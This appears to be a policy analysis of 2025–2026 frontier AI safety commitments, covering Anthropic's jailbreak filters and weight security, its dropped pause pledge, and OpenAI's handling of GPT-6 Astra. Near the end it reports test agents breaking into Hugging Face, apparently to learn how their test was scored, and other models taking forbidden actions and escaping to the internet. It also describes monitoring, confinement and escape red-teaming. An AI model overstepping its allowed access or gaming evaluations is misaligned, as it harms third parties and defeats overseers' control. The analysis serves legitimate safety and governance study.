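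Anthropic also argues that successful jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. It compared the jailbroken answers with answers from a version of the model without safeguards, scoring both for relevant details. Averaged over the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored about 4.8 and the others about 7.0. But, as Anthropic acknowledges, the participants moved on as soon as they reached a passing score, so they had no reason to get more detail. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher. These figures are weak evidence that an attacker who kept trying would get poor help.

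Automated tests of the classifiers that Anthropic was preparing to release gave these results:

| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Questions from Anthropic's own trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
| About 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Jailbreaks that had worked in earlier outside testing | 98.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert questions | 72.3% |
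| WMDP, a set of questions that stand in for weapons knowledge | 64.6% |

Anthropic did not aim for 100 percent on the last two, because their creators had left out the most dangerous material. The older classifiers, which had withstood the invited testers, blocked 93.1 percent of the earlier successful jailbreaks, a lower rate than the new ones achieved. But the high rates apply mostly to known attacks, and a determined attacker would look for a new one.

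Anthropic also tested how well it could respond to new attacks. Its researchers divided about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming into an older and a newer half. They had a language model write variations on the older attacks, trained a classifier on these, and tested it on the newer half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though putting it into service could take days. It also raised more false alarms, blocking 21.5 percent of the questions in one set on ordinary advanced biology, up from 17.9 percent.

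The human tests did not directly measure the system that Anthropic released. They covered chemistry, while the new filters covered biology, and the released classifiers were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic listed these differences and warned that the released system might be less robust.

Anthropic estimated that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten, or at most 6 to 12 days of a two-month weapons project. Such interruptions are a serious obstacle if an attacker needs steady help for weeks, but much less of one if a single long session is enough to get a workable plan. Anthropic recognised that a single session might be enough and was less confident in its safeguards against that case.

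That is a weaker test than Karnofsky's, under which a determined actor must "reliably fail". Anthropic read its standard as requiring significant obstacles to the most likely routes to harm, and acknowledged that others could read it more strictly. It argued that stricter readings would impose burdens out of proportion to their benefits, and that the policy already allowed for some defences failing by providing for monitoring and quick repair.

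### The security standard

The other half of ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Unlike the deployment standard, this one lists the attackers it covers: activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that attack many targets at once. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic excluded them because it judged that a model at this level would add little to their ability to do harm.

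Anthropic added more than 100 controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights, which are so large that copying them out would be slow. With invented figures, a 2-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy at 1 megabyte per second, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected them to make undetected theft very difficult only "over time", so in May 2025 this defence was still largely in development.

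An employee also needed a colleague's approval to access the weights, so a thief could not reach them with one stolen account alone. The employee had to use a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expired automatically. Company computers ran only approved software, and changes to sensitive code needed extra review. Security and related work occupied 5.2 percent of Anthropic's staff, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent that the policy had anticipated.

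Anthropic describes audits, simulated break-ins and penetration testing, but it published no results from them comparable to the jailbreak figures. One reason for secrecy is that a list of weaknesses would help thieves. But outsiders had to judge security mainly from a description of the controls, whereas they could examine much of the argument for the deployment measures.

### The change to the insider rule

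On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy. The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the security standard. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated insiders", whether or not a state was involved. It defined them as those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic called this a "minor revision" on its public list of changes.

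Critics disagreed, because the definition could include a large share of the technical staff. Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes the weights, or how many people could request access to one. Employees with access to the weights are the insiders best able to steal them, and RAND's third security level also covers insiders.

The change might also weaken protection against outsiders. Criminal groups, which Anthropic still promised to stop, often break in by taking over an employee's account. If the company cannot withstand an engineer who wants to steal the weights, it may not withstand a hacker who controls that engineer's computer. The two-person rule partly addresses this because it should hinder both, but a dishonest engineer can still invent a convincing reason for access and get approval from a trusting colleague.

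According to the critics, Anthropic justified the change by arguing that theft adds little to the risk of amateurs building weapons, and that the other danger at this level, automation of entry-level AI research, does not depend on theft either. The argument about amateurs has some merit, because someone with a basic science degree is unlikely to recruit an Anthropic engineer and could more easily try to jailbreak the public product. But an insider could steal the weights for money and sell or publish them, and amateurs could then use the model without any filters. In its deployment report, Anthropic considers the possibility that a stolen model becomes widely available, but judges it unlikely, partly because of the security standard.

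The argument about research is less convincing. A rival with a stolen model could use it to speed up its own work while taking fewer precautions. ASL-3 security also had to be enough for every more capable model until Anthropic reached the next threshold, so a gap that mattered little for Opus 4 could matter more later.

The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic could not meet the old security standard and lowered it to avoid a breach. The public evidence does not settle this. Anthropic may have had temporary measures that met the standard but were too burdensome to maintain. If it had failed the standard, Version 2.2 called for temporary measures of equal strength or, if these were impossible, deletion of the weights. It also barred training of comparable or more capable models until the security was ready. Missing the deployment standard would have restricted only the product,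 because the policy allowed training to continue as long as the security standard was met. A company under competitive pressure therefore had more to gain from relaxing its security promise than its deployment promise.

Separating the two standards helped critics see that Anthropic had changed one footnote about one group of attackers and left the deployment standard the same. If Anthropic had promised only "adequate ASL-3 safeguards", a change in who counted as an attacker might never have appeared in writing. But the separation would have helped little without the list of attackers and the marked-up comparison of versions that Anthropic publishes. The label "ASL-3" did not change, and the activation report lists sophisticated insiders as outside the standard but does not mention that the exclusion was eight days old.

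A looser reading of the deployment standard would be harder to detect. Anthropic defined "robust to persistent attempts" in its safeguards report without changing the policy, so comparing policy versions would not reveal it. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, most recently as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

### The division in European and Californian law

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has separate commitments for the two kinds of protection. Commitment 5 requires developers to reduce the risks from a model to an acceptable level through safety mitigations, such as filters and training the model to refuse. Commitment 6, which METR quotes, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for models and the physical infrastructure they run on, so that the risks from theft,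 unauthorised access and unauthorised release are acceptable. Both apply throughout a model's life, so developers cannot postpone them until launch.

These commitments go beyond disclosure, because a developer that signs the code must put protections in place and achieve a result. But they set no common minimum, such as one of RAND's levels. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached, and decides which risks are acceptable. Signing is voluntary and offers a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and it set 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's power to enforce them.

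California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, places duties directly on large developers. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, its approach to capability thresholds and mitigations for catastrophic risk. A separate item covers practices to secure unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This item is broader than Karnofsky's model weight security in that it covers tampering as well as theft. It applies only to unreleased weights, so developers remain free to publish them.

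The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk can come from storing a model as well as from deploying it. Qualifying incidents include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Such an attack could happen even if no customer jailbreaks the model and no outsider steals it.

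Senate Bill 53 sets no minimum strength for any protection, so a developer whose framework makes only modest promises can comply by keeping them. Because breaking an ambitious promise may violate the law, the bill could discourage detailed commitments, but it also gives published ones legal weight that the voluntary policies of 2023 and 2024 lacked.

The law would not have prevented a change like Anthropic's. A developer must describe how it secures weights against people inside the company, but it may state that its standard does not cover some of them. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A dispute like the one over version 2.2 would be about whether excluding the employees with the best access to the weights is a material change or, as Anthropic put it, a minor revision.

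## 2026: revised pause commitments and incidents caused by the models themselves

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a general if-then commitment of the kind Karnofsky had described. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), inadequate safeguards no longer lead to a pause as a general rule.

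Anthropic's reason is that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do useful safety research. The company says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

### What Anthropic promises, recommends and aims for

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

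| | Anthropic promises alone | Anthropic recommends to the whole industry | Anthropic's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Keep ASL-3 security or better | Roughly RAND's level 4 for models that help create novel weapons or automate research; for research models, also protection against employees with full access | Research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers |
| Deployment | Keep ASL-3 filters, access checks and jailbreak hunting, and extend them to novel weapons | Even well-resourced teams are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably | Internal red teaming that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks as outside bounty hunters |

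Anthropic has not lowered its containment or deployment protections against the danger in Karnofsky's original example, a novice with a basic science education. But a model that could replace the rare specialists needed for a novel weapon would be useful to a team with millions of dollars. Anthropic thinks such a model needs security that can withstand state-backed groups, but on its own it promises only ASL-3, which does not cover states that target the company specifically. Anthropic also excluded insider threats from its own security standard in 2025, and now recommends that developers of models that can automate research guard against every employee, including the chief executive.

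Anthropic declared one deployment goal met on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounty programmes that ran from April to September. The goal covered only filters for chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic judged the result itself.

### When Anthropic would still delay

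Version 3.4 of the policy, in force from 8 July 2026, contains two promises to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. But Anthropic does not promise to delay if a competitor with weak protections is close behind. A model's ability to coach novices in making biological weapons also no longer triggers a promised delay by itself.

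Anthropic also changed its definition of "highly capable". In February, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. The July version describes acceleration as doubling the normal rate. If a combined measure of computing power and better methods normally grows ninefold in a year, at double the rate it would achieve two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

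Anthropic would not count this part of the threshold as met if AI tools greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. That makes sense for detecting runaway progress, but a company could depend heavily on AI for its research without triggering the delay promises, as long as its models could not yet replace its researchers entirely.

Since April, Anthropic has added that it may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, which leaves the decision to the company.

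### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, so he is defending his own work and his employer's. He says the old rules achieved different things for deployment than for security.

Karnofsky calls resistance to jailbreaks a partial success. Teams with different managers and priorities had to work together to build the filters into the product, keep their costs down, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and persuade partners that offer Claude on other platforms to use them. A published requirement gave these teams a common goal, and he believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without it. He is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

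The policy's effect on security was more mixed. It led Anthropic to expand its security work and to limit how fast data could leave its systems. But Karnofsky worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements that protect against a wider range of attacks. Staff disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it required protecting the weights from skilled employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover such employees, and he believes Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without the data limits.

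The next levels troubled Karnofsky most. People at Anthropic understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves, and perhaps against state-backed jailbreaking, once models became capable enough. Company leaders thought models could reach that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or restricting Anthropic's work so severely that the effect would be similar. Anyone at Anthropic who concluded that a model had crossed the threshold would therefore be calling for a halt. He does not think the company's judgements were unreasonable, but he felt strong pressure to find that its models were below the threshold or that its protections were on track.

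Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would alert the world. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from novices was high, but could not show that it was low either. He expects this uncertainty to last a long time. If Anthropic paused alone in the meantime, he thinks, it would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money.

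The pressure he describes is a serious problem for any commitment that a company both assesses and enforces itself. Dropping the consequence is one remedy. Another is to let outsiders make the assessment, but version 3 does little of this. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and requires outside review only if a report covers highly capable models and omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, asks for it.

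### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics say Anthropic removed the part that made the policy a commitment. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees had described the policy as binding. Another said people had relied on the promise when making career decisions. They argue that a company hasn't made a commitment if it can rewrite a rule before the rule becomes hard to follow.

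Karnofsky replies that he expected the first version of a new kind of policy to change a great deal. He also says that his earlier writing relied on regulation to make such rules work and allowed for escape clauses, and that he never counted on one company pausing alone. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving a stronger impression.

His 2024 paper supports him on regulation and escape clauses. However, its short definition describes an if-then commitment as a promise to delay if protections are not ready and does not mention rivals, so a reader could easily take the promise as unconditional. His record also does not resolve the complaint about what Anthropic's employees told people.

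Williams and Freund give a more favourable assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which they wrote for the research organisation GovAI, though they speak only for themselves. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors did not have similar ones. The commitments were always formally conditional, but Anthropic allowed people to believe otherwise.

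The old policy started from strong protections that Anthropic could relax if rivals fell short, while the new one starts from weaker protections that Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters because Anthropic no longer has to justify each exception. To relax its protections under the old policy, it would have had to make the case for regulation to the American government. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed such an exception, but feared that other developers would learn that these promises lapse when they become inconvenient, though they could also learn this from a rewrite.

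Williams and Freund at first disliked the update but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy the weaker promises without the new reporting. They are also unsure whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to keep even its unilateral promises. But they had already doubted that it would carry out a costly pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They value the Risk Reports, especially because these cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

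### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still ties safeguards to capability thresholds. The company may not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

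GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find new vulnerabilities and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without step-by-step human direction.

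In August, before that confirmation, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls, stopped deployment-oriented reinforcement learning for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It also tightened security in its research environments and expanded the monitoring of models' written reasoning, as described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent.

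The release began on 3 September, two days after OpenAI confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. This arrangement depends on OpenAI controlling access, so it might fail if the weights were stolen.

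The Critical rule requires safeguards during development, but development was nearly over when OpenAI confirmed that the rule applied, so the precautions in August covered only the last weeks. To cover earlier training under such a rule, a developer needs to act on forecasts or leave a wide margin below the threshold.

According to Constantin, OpenAI was rewriting the framework on 18 August. It still used the April 2025 version when it rated Astra, and it does not appear to have published a replacement by late November. By then, however, it had begun requiring safety cases and had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

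### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored. The break-in happened during testing, before customer misuse could be an issue.

Karnofsky's two requirements of September 2024 do not cover this incident, because no user had jailbroken the model to get the attack and no outsider had stolen the weights. A developer whose model refused every harmful request and whose weights were perfectly secure could have caused the same incident. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all disclosed similar cases since July, in which models under test took unplanned or forbidden actions.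 Some models reached the internet and broke into websites, so far without serious consequences.

SaferAI's "containment" does cover the incident, because it includes keeping an agentic model confined. However, the usual controls against theft may do little to confine an agent. Limits on how fast data can leave slow the copying of weights, but an agent can do harm by sending far less data than the weights contain.

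OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and isolates them in several layers. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they should be separated from. This tests confinement much as red teaming tests refusals. Some of these controls also hinder thieves, so there is good reason for the same engineers to work on both problems. Even so, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that the company should not rely on isolation alone. OpenAI monitors all internal uses in which models have access to tools, and as models gain wider access it relies more on their alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches human intentions.

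Incidents caused by the models themselves are an argument for a third category of mitigation, alongside containment and deployment. Refusals and weight security protect against people, and a developer can test them by asking people to attack. Harm that a model causes unprompted needs separate tests and a separate capability threshold, based on what the model can do alone and what it can access. The protections must also be in place whenever the model runs, including during tests of how dangerous it is.

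SaferAI's third category, assurance, is too narrow for this because it covers only evidence that a model will behave safely. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that when OpenAI rewrote its guidelines for model behaviour in October to put human intent at the centre, it said that current models did not fully follow them. Karnofsky's December 2024 version, a plan for avoiding, detecting or countering rogue behaviour, fits better because it can include confinement and monitoring as well as evidence about the model.

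Anthropic's policy already has a similar category, for models that could carry out sabotage from inside important organisations. Anthropic recommends limits on access, code review, monitoring and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive, but acting alone it promises only to describe the risks and its monitoring in its Risk Reports. The category covers only sabotage that would irreversibly and substantially raise the chance of a later global catastrophe, so a break-in at a single company would probably not qualify.

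### Copying a model through its public interface

Distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them, can give an ordinary user some of the benefits of stealing the model. It doesn't require access to the weights, so any failure is on the deployment side. But the result resembles theft, because the copy runs outside the original developer's control.

Anthropic originally treated distillation attacks as a security problem. Its ASL-2 security standard included protection against them until October 2024, when Anthropic removed the requirement because models at that level had not reached dangerous thresholds. It said distillation remained a concern for more capable models.

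Filters can help by denying a copier answers about weapons to train on. Fixing jailbreaks quickly helps less against copying than against a long weapons project, because a copier can keep and train on every answer collected before the fix. Limiting how much customers can ask and checking who they are would therefore provide some of the protection that weight security provides.

### Anthropic's pause in November

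On 30 November 2026, nine months after it dropped the pledge to pause, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and build computing systems that better protect weights from theft. It will review its progress in January and extend the delay if it is not satisfied.

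Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the delay was proactive and not caused by any particular incident or risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still describes stopping AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing down and proposes legislation on testing, outside evaluators and the pace of development. His proposals partly answer Williams and Freund's objection that a company so worried about its competitors should push harder for regulation.

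The pause supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can act cautiously without a rigid promise. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if caution required a greater sacrifice, since the company controls how long the pause lasts.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, which gives the company time to examine the model first. The wait restricts Anthropic's own use of the model and does not prevent customers from misusing it or thieves from stealing it.
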